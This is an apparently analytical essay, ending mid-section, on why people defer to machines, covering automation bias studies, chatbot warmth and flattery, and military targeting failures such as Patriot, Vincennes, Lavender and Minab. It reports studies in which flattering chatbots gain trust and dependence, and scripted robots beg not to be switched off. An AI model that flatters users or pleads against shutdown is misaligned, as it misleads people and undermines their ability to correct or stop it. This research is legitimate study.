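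People may defer to a machine without any affection for it, because checking its output takes attention and the machine is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency (monitoring an automated system too little). They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They proposed an attention-based model to explain both complacency and automation bias.

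Suppose software gets 98 of 100 recommendations right, and each takes a minute to check. An operator who checks them all spends 50 minutes for every error she finds. If she also has to monitor a radio and steer a vehicle, she may reasonably skip most of the checks, although she will miss some errors.

If an operator defers to the software because her attention is limited, she should defer more when she gets another task and less when checking becomes quicker. Replacing the software with an unfamiliar system that she knows is equally accurate should make no difference. If she defers because she is attached to the software, replacing it should reduce her deference, and she should defer to the old system even when she has plenty of time to check it.

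People could also defer more to a friendly or humanlike machine because they take its manner as a sign of competence. They would then trust it too much without being attached to it.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of humanlike features with simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

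The robot had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It disagreed with them in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

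| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

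In the rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. Over the whole task the loss was about half as large, because people almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed.

Participants would have found it difficult to tell from the robot's frequent disagreement that it was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so. Someone who thinks they are right only 55% of the time should expect a robot that is right 90% of the time to disagree with them in 46% of rounds, or between five and six rounds out of 12. Participants saw six disagreements. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, so many of them may have thought they were close to guessing.

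In the first experiment, some students sat opposite a life-sized humanoid robot with a moving face and arms, while others saw the same robot projected on a screen. Both versions had about the same influence.

The second experiment compared three on-screen machines: the humanoid, a box with cameras that spoke the same lines (such as "I don't agree") in the same voice, and a box that looked the same but gave its advice in text and didn't react to participants' choices. When the machine disagreed, participants changed their identification in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking box and 65.1% with the text-only box. Speech and social reactions therefore had a small effect, and a humanlike body didn't add to it. Each person faced six disagreements, so the talking box led to only about a quarter of an extra change per person compared with the text-only box.

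However, the contrast between the machines was rather weak. Even the text-only box had explained the task aloud at the start, and participants rated it only slightly less humanlike than the humanoid (2.3 versus 2.6 out of 5). They also found all three machines about equally likeable, so the experiment can't show whether people defer more to a machine they like.

Perceived competence seems to have mattered more. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. Participants in the second experiment also thought the robot was better at the task than they were. They gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying having followed it.

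The attention account doesn't explain these results well either. Participants had no competing task and could take as long as they liked to answer. They deferred because they were unsure and couldn't look at the symbols again to check. Those who kept their answer despite the robot's disagreement had been more confident in it from the start.

In both experiments, participants were more likely to change their identification if they had first identified enemies rather than civilians, with estimated odds of a change about 1.6 times as high. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, and suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to attack than to bad advice to hold fire. Neither attachment nor the effort of checking would produce this difference, because the robot and the task were the same in both cases. Participants seem to have considered what would happen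 if the advice was wrong.

The participants were civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military target identification. Trained personnel might defer less, as the West Point cadets did when identifying aircraft.

### Talking about a machine as a person

Another simulation tested whether people who speak of a machine as a person also trust it more. The 44 participants worked in pairs, and each pair carried out aerial reconnaissance with a synthetic pilot, a software agent that acted as the third team member. The researchers recorded whether participants spoke of the pilot as a person or an object.

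Speaking of the synthetic pilot as a person, for example by calling it "he", did not correlate with questionnaire measures of trust or anthropomorphism. The researchers suggest that people talk this way because it makes communication easier. Over time, the two people on a team became more alike in how much they personified the pilot and how much they trusted it.

Speaking of the pilot as an object was more informative. The more often people did this, the less trustworthy and humanlike they considered the pilot. Neither way of speaking was related to how well the team performed.

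With 44 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak link between personifying talk and trust. It also doesn't show whether people who said "he" would have followed the pilot into a mistake. But the result supports treating a robot's name or pronoun as weak evidence of how its operator will respond to its advice.

### Warmth, names and flattery

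People often rate friendly machines as more trustworthy. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (2021), participants watched videos of a robot advising a player on where an object was hidden in a shell game. They rated the robot as more trustworthy when it behaved warmly, but they risked nothing by giving that rating.

The effect is less consistent when people have to act on their trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with a chatbot about everyday subjects. The most humanlike version had a human name, used informal language and showed warmth and empathy. People found it more humanlike than the plainest version and sent it more messages. But when they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards, they gave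 both versions about the same amount.

The humanlike version didn't seem more competent or intelligent, which may be why people didn't entrust more to it. Opposite reactions could also have offset each other in the average, since humanlike features increased stated trust in Brazil, while one humanlike design reduced it in Japan.

Giving AI advisers names and faces also had little effect on how often people followed their advice in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). Participants predicted people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices, and then saw advice from three AI systems. For some participants, the systems had human names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. In the income task, when most of the systems disagreed with them, participants switched to the majority's answer in 63% of cases with the humanlike advisers and 64% with the plain ones. The figures were 41% and 40% for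 reoffending, and 52% and 45% for dating. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a study with groups of about 30 people would usually miss a real difference of ten percentage points.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides the clearest sign that warmth can mislead. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong half the time. The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral one but added emojis and phrases like "Amazing question!" Participants could check the answers online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

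People accepted wrong answers more often from the warm chatbot. The estimated effect is large enough that someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. But warmth didn't significantly reduce the number of questions people got right. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer may have chosen another wrong one.

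Warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked. That depended much more on the person, since 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less, but general trust in chatbots is not attachment to a particular one.

The same researchers found no effect of warmth on decisions in a larger experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to address the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget afterwards rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. The differences between the warm and neutral versions were no larger than chance could explain.

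Participants who thought the assistant was competent were more likely to follow it, whereas emotional trust in it had no significant effect on their decisions. Because they rated the assistant afterwards, their decisions may have influenced the ratings. The scenario also had no correct answer, so the fact that participants switched their decisions shows that the assistant influenced them, but not that they relied on it too much.

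Flattery works differently from warmth because a flattering system often agrees with its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated a flattering model 6% to 8% higher for capability and reliability, and 6% to 9% higher for integrity, than a non-flattering one. But a system that mostly agrees with an operator gives them little to defer to, so the greater danger in targeting would be that it confirms the operator's own mistake. Holbrook and colleagues found that people who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, even though its agreement was random.

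### Liking and longer acquaintance

The best evidence that liking itself leads to reliance comes from *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (Merritt, 2011). Participants watched video clips that put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. Happier participants liked and trusted the system more, though the clips had nothing to do with how well it worked.

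Early in the task, liking was the only factor measured that significantly predicted how much people relied on the system. Later, trust predicted it instead. Perceived accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any stage. Merritt influenced people's moods but did not directly control how much they liked the system, so another difference between people may explain part of the link between liking and reliance.

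Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern when participants received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants ignored both, but among those who used the advice, people who liked the automation more than the person came to rely on it relatively more during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust made a significant difference.

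Liking may therefore matter most before people have much experience with a machine. Concern about attachment is based on the opposite pattern, in which a bond grows over months of use. The X-ray task was too short for participants to form such a bond, so it can't rule out that pattern.

The experiment that came closest to testing a longer acquaintance lasted three weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied 1,364 people, who either discussed personal matters with an AI system or belonged to a comparison group without one. People usually preferred to seek advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of a flattering system than among users of a neutral one. The difference was linked to feeling understood by the AI, not to greater certainty.

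This finding comes closer to showing a bond than any of the shorter experiments, but the difference appeared early and persisted, which doesn't suggest a bond that kept growing. The researchers also measured whom people wanted to ask, not whether they followed wrong advice. In a military unit, an operator with a similar preference might consult colleagues less, giving them fewer chances to spot an error.

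### How much deference attachment could explain

Attachment explains little of the deference that researchers have observed so far, because people deferred a great deal to machines they had just met. In Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, people changed their answers in 69% of disagreements with the talking box and 65% of those with the text-only box. Speech and social reactions thus account for about 6% of the deference to the talking box, and this effect of humanlike behaviour does not necessarily involve a bond.

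None of these experiments measured the effect of attachment in operators who have worked with the same system for a year. That effect could be much larger than 6%.

Attachment can increase deference only a little when an operator is unsure or too busy to check, because that operator is already likely to defer. It could matter more when the operator has time to check and good reason to think the machine is wrong. Holbrook and colleagues' more confident participants tended to keep their own answers in that situation, so attachment that made such people defer would be easier to detect and more dangerous.

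## Why do operators fail to override a machine, or to switch it off?

In experiments, some people hesitate to switch off a robot that begs to stay on, and a few leave it running. In the best-known military failures, by contrast, the people involved had little time, poor information or training that taught them to trust the system. The main accounts don't describe anyone accepting a machine's decision because they were fond of the machine. In one frequently cited case, the USS *Vincennes*, the machine's data were right but the crew believed something else.

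### Robots that ask to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The robot suggested colours, giving some participants clever suggestions and others poor ones, and it was either polite or pushy. The instructions warned everyone that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter ordered the shutdown over a walkie-talkie, the robot started to beg, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

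In a study by Bartneck and colleagues, all 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. On average they took 34.5 seconds with the clever, polite robot and 11.8 seconds with the less clever, pushy one. The other two versions took 15 and 18 seconds. Turning the dial took less than two seconds, so nearly all of this time was delay. According to a radio report on KAZU's website (2013), people argued with the robot and apologised to it, so some of the delay may have been ordinary politeness towards a talking machine. Only eight people played with the clever, polite robot, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great caution about the results.

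In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot told some participants jokes and personal stories, and was strictly businesslike with others. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected, saying it was scared it would not "brighten up again".

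Of the 43 people who heard this objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Two were curious whether the robot would keep interacting, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

If attachment were the cause, liking the robot should have mattered more. People liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards. But they were not significantly more likely to leave it on, and liking didn't explain how long they hesitated. Participants who switched off an objecting robot took 14.4 seconds on average when it had been businesslike and 6.2 seconds when it had been chatty. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that the businesslike robot's sudden outburst confused people because it clashed with the robot's earlier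 manner.

This experiment extended the earlier one rather than repeating it, and the results only partly agree. Participants took longer to switch off iCat when it had a pleasant manner, but less time to switch off a pleasant Nao that objected. The instructions also differed. Bartneck's team ordered participants to switch the robot off, and all of them did, whereas Horstmann's team only permitted it. The 13 people who left Nao on were therefore not disobeying an order, and their choice had no consequences for them.

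People given clear instructions have done harsher things to robots than switch them off. Horstmann and colleagues describe one experiment in which every participant gave a robot the strongest available electric shock, and another in which every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to. In the hammer experiment, *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007), the robot's intelligence affected how destructively people behaved, though practical problems compromised the data.

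Soldiers usually have orders, so a machine's plea to stay on would probably delay them more often than stop them. Participants who switched Nao off took about five seconds longer on average when it objected. Some soldiers might hesitate less, because participants with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about the same time whether or not Nao objected.

Difficulty in switching a robot off is also easy to mistake for reluctance. Only 36 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off managed it at the first attempt, and 11 needed the experimenter's help. Horstmann and colleagues avoided this problem by timing the first push of the button, since the time to actual shutdown would have included any fumbling.

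### Two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report, the Patriot system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the battery. The crew sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They could have held their fire, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But they thought a missile was coming at them, and their training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. The battery's own communications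 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to headquarters.

The second was a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without anyone deciding to accept a recommendation to shoot. To prevent the launch, someone would have had to realise beforehand that in automatic mode the battery would fire once the launchers were ready.

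The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that operators learned in training to trust its software. This explains the crews' behaviour without assuming that they were attached to the system. A crew fond of its radar would have had one more reason to fire at the Tornado, which they mistook for a missile heading for the radar. But the crew also thought their own lives were in danger, so fondness could have added very little.

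### What the *Vincennes* crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of a crew rejecting a correct identification by its combat system.

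The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports part of this account. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a code consistent with a civilian flight. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry suggested that this crew member's equipment had picked up a signal from a different aircraft at the airport. It concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

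However, the combat system had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. It displayed altitudes and transponder codes that the crew had to interpret, and military aircraft could also transmit the civilian type of code. The crew's error was therefore to misread and misreport the system's data rather than to overrule its recommendation.

The captain could have held fire. According to the inquiry, he had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first learning of a possible threat to deciding to shoot, and he relied heavily on what his crew told him in that time. Later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Trusting the data on the screens more might have saved the airliner, so the case is a poor example of excessive loyalty to a machine.

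### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The reports of very fast target approvals in Gaza come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in *+972 Magazine* and Local Call in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he approved dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the person was male. He felt he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

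The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described its software as a tool for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't easily check the officers' accounts or the military's denial.

If the officer's account is accurate, he could have rejected a target but had little information to base a rejection on. Lack of time can't fully explain the speed, since 50 approvals at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. Abraham's sources described pressure from superiors to produce more targets, and said that an early check had found the system right about 90% of the time. At that rate, officers who approved every target would approve about ten wrongly marked people in every hundred, and they reportedly knew this.

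Their stated reasons for trusting the system were almost the opposite of attachment. In testimony that Abraham shared with the *Guardian*, one officer expressed no feelings for the machine. He said that he and his colleagues had all lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October, and that the machine made the work easier by doing it "coldly".

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, though other counts differ. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces carried out the strike by mistake.

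People had several chances to prevent it. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The analyst recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly set the coordinates using old data without checking them against current images.

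Other people would have reviewed the target in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that these reviewers had little reason to doubt it was a military site unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. There was also an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone used it.

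A senior officer had to approve each target, according to Harici, a Turkish outlet summarising CNN's reporting. CNN's sources said the database contained automated warnings that the intelligence was out of date. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, two of the sources said that senior commanders, rushing to provide targets, bypassed these warnings for "expediency". If this is right, the commanders overrode a machine that was correct.

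The role of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for gathering intelligence and planning strikes, is less clear. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and a target list the military had built over decades. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts may be true, because software can recommend a target that people wrongly entered in a database years earlier.

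*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and that it flagged nothing. Anyone who took the lack of a flag to mean that the target was sound made an omission error. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The personnel may therefore have relied on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing. The company has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies.

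The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not published them as of 26 November. An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that CENTCOM had received the findings in April and that they were delayed because further investigation was needed. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that top officials intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. For now, the published explanations depend heavily on unnamed sources, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

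The personnel who expected Maven to catch old intelligence had too much confidence in it, but these accounts contain no evidence that anyone was attached to it.

### Time, workload and missing information

Time pressure played a part in all these cases. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. That average isn't the time spent reviewing each target, because many people worked at once and did much of the work beforehand. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it.

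Workload can have the same effect even when no single decision is urgent. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report, the Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. One person couldn't have examined a thousand targets in a day, even if they were sceptical of the software.

Extra time helps only if the operator can find information that contradicts the machine. The Patriot crew had no direct link to headquarters, and the reviewers of the Minab target may never have seen the analyst's note. A similar error can happen without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021.

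### Protection from blame

An operator may also let a machine's decision stand to avoid blame. If the decision is wrong, they can say that they followed an approved system, whereas overriding a correct decision would plainly be their own mistake.

Fear of blame could lead an officer to follow a system that the officer believes is probably wrong. Suppose an officer expects four times as much blame for wrongly overriding the system as for wrongly following it, and the two mistakes would do equal harm. If *p* is the officer's estimate of the probability that the system is wrong, the expected blame is *p* for following it and 4(1 − *p*) for overriding it. Overriding therefore carries less expected blame only if *p* is greater than 80%. An officer who cared only about preventing harm would override the system whenever *p* was above 50%, but one who cared only about blame would follow it even when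 70% sure that it was wrong.

This motive is plausible, but the four incidents provide little direct evidence of it. The officer in Gaza who called himself a stamp of approval said the process saved time, not that it protected him. After Minab, Palantir pointed to the data, and Albergotti's sources pointed to human analysts. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven programme, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. These arguments show how people divide blame after a disaster, but not whether anyone expected to escape it when they approved the target.

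The *Vincennes* case is a partial counterexample, because the crew contradicted the ship's own data and nobody was disciplined. But it is only one case, and the crew thought they were under attack. An officer who rejects a machine's recommendation in a calm headquarters might expect much less sympathy.

Fear of blame can also lead to more overrides. If commanders punish an officer for every civilian death but rarely ask about enemy fighters who got away, the officer has good reason to reject even sound recommendations to strike.

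### What can pass for attachment

Blame avoidance is probably the easiest of these reasons to mistake for attachment. An officer who doubts a recommendation but approves it to avoid blame, and later defends the system, can look loyal to the machine. A crew trained to trust its equipment can also look attached when it accepts what the equipment shows without question. Observers can recognise time pressure more easily if they know how long the operator had, and missing information if they can see what was on the screen.

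Researchers could separate these causes in a simulator by changing one condition at a time.

| Reason for not overriding | What an observer might notice | Change that should make overrides more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | The operator favours one particular machine | Swap it for an identical machine with no shared history |
| Blame avoidance | The operator follows advice they privately doubt | Judge wrong overrides and wrong approvals equally |
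| Trained trust | The operator rarely questions any machine of that type | Let the operator practise on cases where it is wrong |
| Time pressure or workload | The operator approves quickly and asks nothing | Allow more time or add staff |
| Missing information | The operator confidently approves a wrong answer | Show the evidence that contradicts it |

The swap in the first row would also distinguish attachment from blame avoidance. An officer who follows a system to avoid blame should treat an identical replacement the same way, because it offers the same protection.

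## What do drone crews and Ukraine's expendable robots show?

Drone crews and Ukrainian robot operators show few signs of attachment to their machines, although researchers have hardly asked them about it. Drone crews report their strongest feelings about people, especially the troops they protect. In Ukraine, robots on the most dangerous routes rarely last long enough for an operator to build up a history with them. The evidence of how operators feel about these robots is a handful of remarks in the press.

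### Crews who never touch their aircraft

Different teams share a large military drone, even during a single flight. The Independent Medical Expert Group (2020), which advises the British government on compensation for the armed forces, describes this arrangement for the Reaper, an armed aircraft 66 feet wide. A launch team in the Middle East handles take-off and landing. In between, a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator carry out the mission from a base in England or Nevada. In 2015 the two British squadrons also began handing aircraft to each other in mid-flight, so that crews could avoid working when they were most tired.

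Drone crews lack several of the experiences that may make soldiers attached to a ground robot. They don't repair the aircraft, they don't share its danger, and they are unlikely to owe their lives to it. They work shifts of ten hours or more, but presumably not always with the same aircraft.

Research on these crews can't confirm this reasoning, because it mostly concerns stress and reactions to killing. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) describes a US Air Force survey of 1,094 crew members from 17 squadrons, about half of those eligible. The survey found high levels of distress in 10.7% and high levels of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) symptoms in 1.6%, or about 17 people. In a 2010 survey, the figures were about 20% and 5%. The crews' main complaints were staff shortages, extra duties, rotating shifts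 and long hours.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) cites a study in which 4.3% of Air Force drone operators had moderate to severe PTSD symptoms, compared with less than 1% in military records and 10–18% of service members returning from deployment. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a medical review, concludes instead that drone operators have about as much PTSD as some combat troops, and cites a study of US Army operators in which 8.2% developed PTSD within 24 months.

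Smaller studies in other countries also had mixed results. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues, 2019) found no probable PTSD among British operators, but 20% had symptoms of moderate depression and 70% said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. According to the Independent Medical Expert Group, the sample was 40 men at an away day that included a briefing on stress, which may have influenced their answers. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that average depression and anxiety scores among 41 Israeli operators were below the levels used for diagnosis.

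Researchers may also need to look for moral injury instead of PTSD. Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal after events that violate a person's moral beliefs. In *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury*, Woolley (2025) argues that Reaper crews are at risk of it. Woolley, a Royal Air Force (RAF) wing commander, thinks the service does too little to prepare crews for killing. *A thematic analysis of the moral injury* used interviews with Reaper personnel and linked moral injury to traumatic images, intense scrutiny and poor psychological training.

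The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a study of PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety in drone crews, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. Researchers could easily add a question to the study about whether crew members would mind losing a particular aircraft.

### The people drone crews care about

The best evidence on drone crews' emotional responses comes from *Distance in War* (Campo, 2015). Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown drones, interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members, all of whom had killed someone remotely. Nearly three-quarters reported an emotional response to their first kill. Crew members most often reported emotional responses about the safety of friendly ground troops, including soldiers they had never met or spoken to.

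Crew members' relationships with each other seem to matter too. Campo found that people whose squadrons didn't usually socialise after missions were more than three times as likely to report negative emotions after a first kill. Socialising may have helped people cope, although squadrons with poor morale may also socialise less.

It is less clear whether crews become attached to the people they watch. Chappelle and colleagues write that they can, and *The Distance Paradox*, an article in an RAF journal, describes a "visual intimacy" that makes targets seem human again. A crew may watch a man with his family for days, kill him, and then see how the family reacts. But Campo found no appreciable difference in psychological responses to killing between crew members who had tracked a target for a long time and those who hadn't. With 111 interviews, he could have missed a moderate difference. Long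 surveillance may also have opposite effects on different crew members, depending on whether they see the target playing with his children or planting bombs.

Campo asked about killing, so his interviews can't rule out that crews were fond of their aircraft. But if a bond distorts these crews' decisions, it is more likely to be their bond with ground troops. A crew anxious about soldiers under fire might be too quick to judge someone nearby a threat.

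Campo's interviews also contain examples of restraint. When he asked about strikes that crews had nearly carried out, 22 interviewees described cases in which they had orders to attack but something felt wrong. They investigated and recommended or demanded a different course of action. All 22 were convinced they had prevented unintended casualties, though this is their own account. They were resisting instructions from people, which may be easier or harder than overriding software.

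### Troops who wanted a pilot overhead

Some of the soldiers whom drones protect prefer manned aircraft when the danger is high. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American controllers and observers, the ground personnel who direct air strikes or help direct them. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that 63% preferred a manned aircraft in scenarios that were very risky for both the aircrew and the ground troops. The figure was almost 90% when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one manned A-10, an attack aircraft designed to support ground troops, than ten A-10s flown by remote control.

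*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Some of the troops Macdonald and Schneider interviewed wanted a pilot who shared the danger, which suggests a bond with a person more than with a machine.

Askonas and Howard object that the question about ten A-10s drew on soldiers' emotional attachment to a beloved aircraft. Soldiers do seem to like the A-10, which got 48% of more than 100 answers when controllers and observers volunteered a preferred aircraft in the survey, according to War on the Rocks. But both options in the question were A-10s, so fondness for the model can't easily explain why people chose the manned one. Preferring a type of aircraft is also different from being attached to a particular machine, especially when the type was built for the job.

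Drone pilots raised more serious objections. In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) point out that the observers in the sample weren't qualified to direct air strikes themselves, and that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are crew members of manned aircraft. Respondents also recruited other respondents, so the sample may have consisted partly of like-minded friends. Above all, Anderson and colleagues argue that a Reaper is a proxy for the person flying it, since a controller speaks to a human pilot by radio whether that pilot is overhead or in Nevada.

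They also contrast the survey with what troops did in combat. During the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger-close", meaning close enough to put friendly troops at significant risk of injury. Troops were therefore willing to use drones in the situations where the survey found the greatest reluctance, though they might have preferred an equally suitable manned aircraft if one had been available. The Reaper's small missiles and ability to stay overhead for hours made it useful in city fighting, regardless of how troops felt about it.

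Askonas and Howard add that drones hit US troops in one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for manned aircraft. They acknowledge that there were more manned aircraft, so the raw counts can't show which was safer per mission. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) predicts that troops will learn to trust drones.

Macdonald and Schneider found only weak evidence that familiarity makes controllers more likely to prefer drones. Controllers who had worked with drones more often than average were slightly more likely to prefer them, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.31). The share who preferred drones was twice as high among those who had more contact than average with drone pilots, but this difference was not statistically significant either (*p* = 0.11). If the second difference is real, contact with drone pilots may increase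 soldiers' preference for drones more than experience with the aircraft does.

### Uncrewed wingmen

Fighter pilots may eventually have stronger reasons than Reaper crews to bond with a drone. Air forces are developing uncrewed wingmen, partly autonomous aircraft that fly alongside a manned one. A wingman would share the pilot's danger and might be shot down in the pilot's place, much as bomb-disposal robots were blown up in place of technicians. A pilot who became attached to a wingman might hold it back from the dangerous tasks it was built for.

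Konaev's *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here* describes the first military flight with an AI co-pilot, aboard an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft in December 2020. The AI controlled the sensors and navigation, and its call sign was ARTUµ, after the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2. It already had that name on its first flight, so the name can't reflect affection that grew over months of flying together.

Anderson and colleagues expected the relationship between aircrews and their aircraft to become more interesting to study once pilots could delegate missions to groups of wingmen. Studies of Reaper crews are a poor guide to that relationship because those crews fly the drone themselves from a safe distance. A better test would have pilots in a simulator choose which of two identical wingmen to send into heavy fire, after flying earlier missions with only one of them.

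### Robots that last three or four missions

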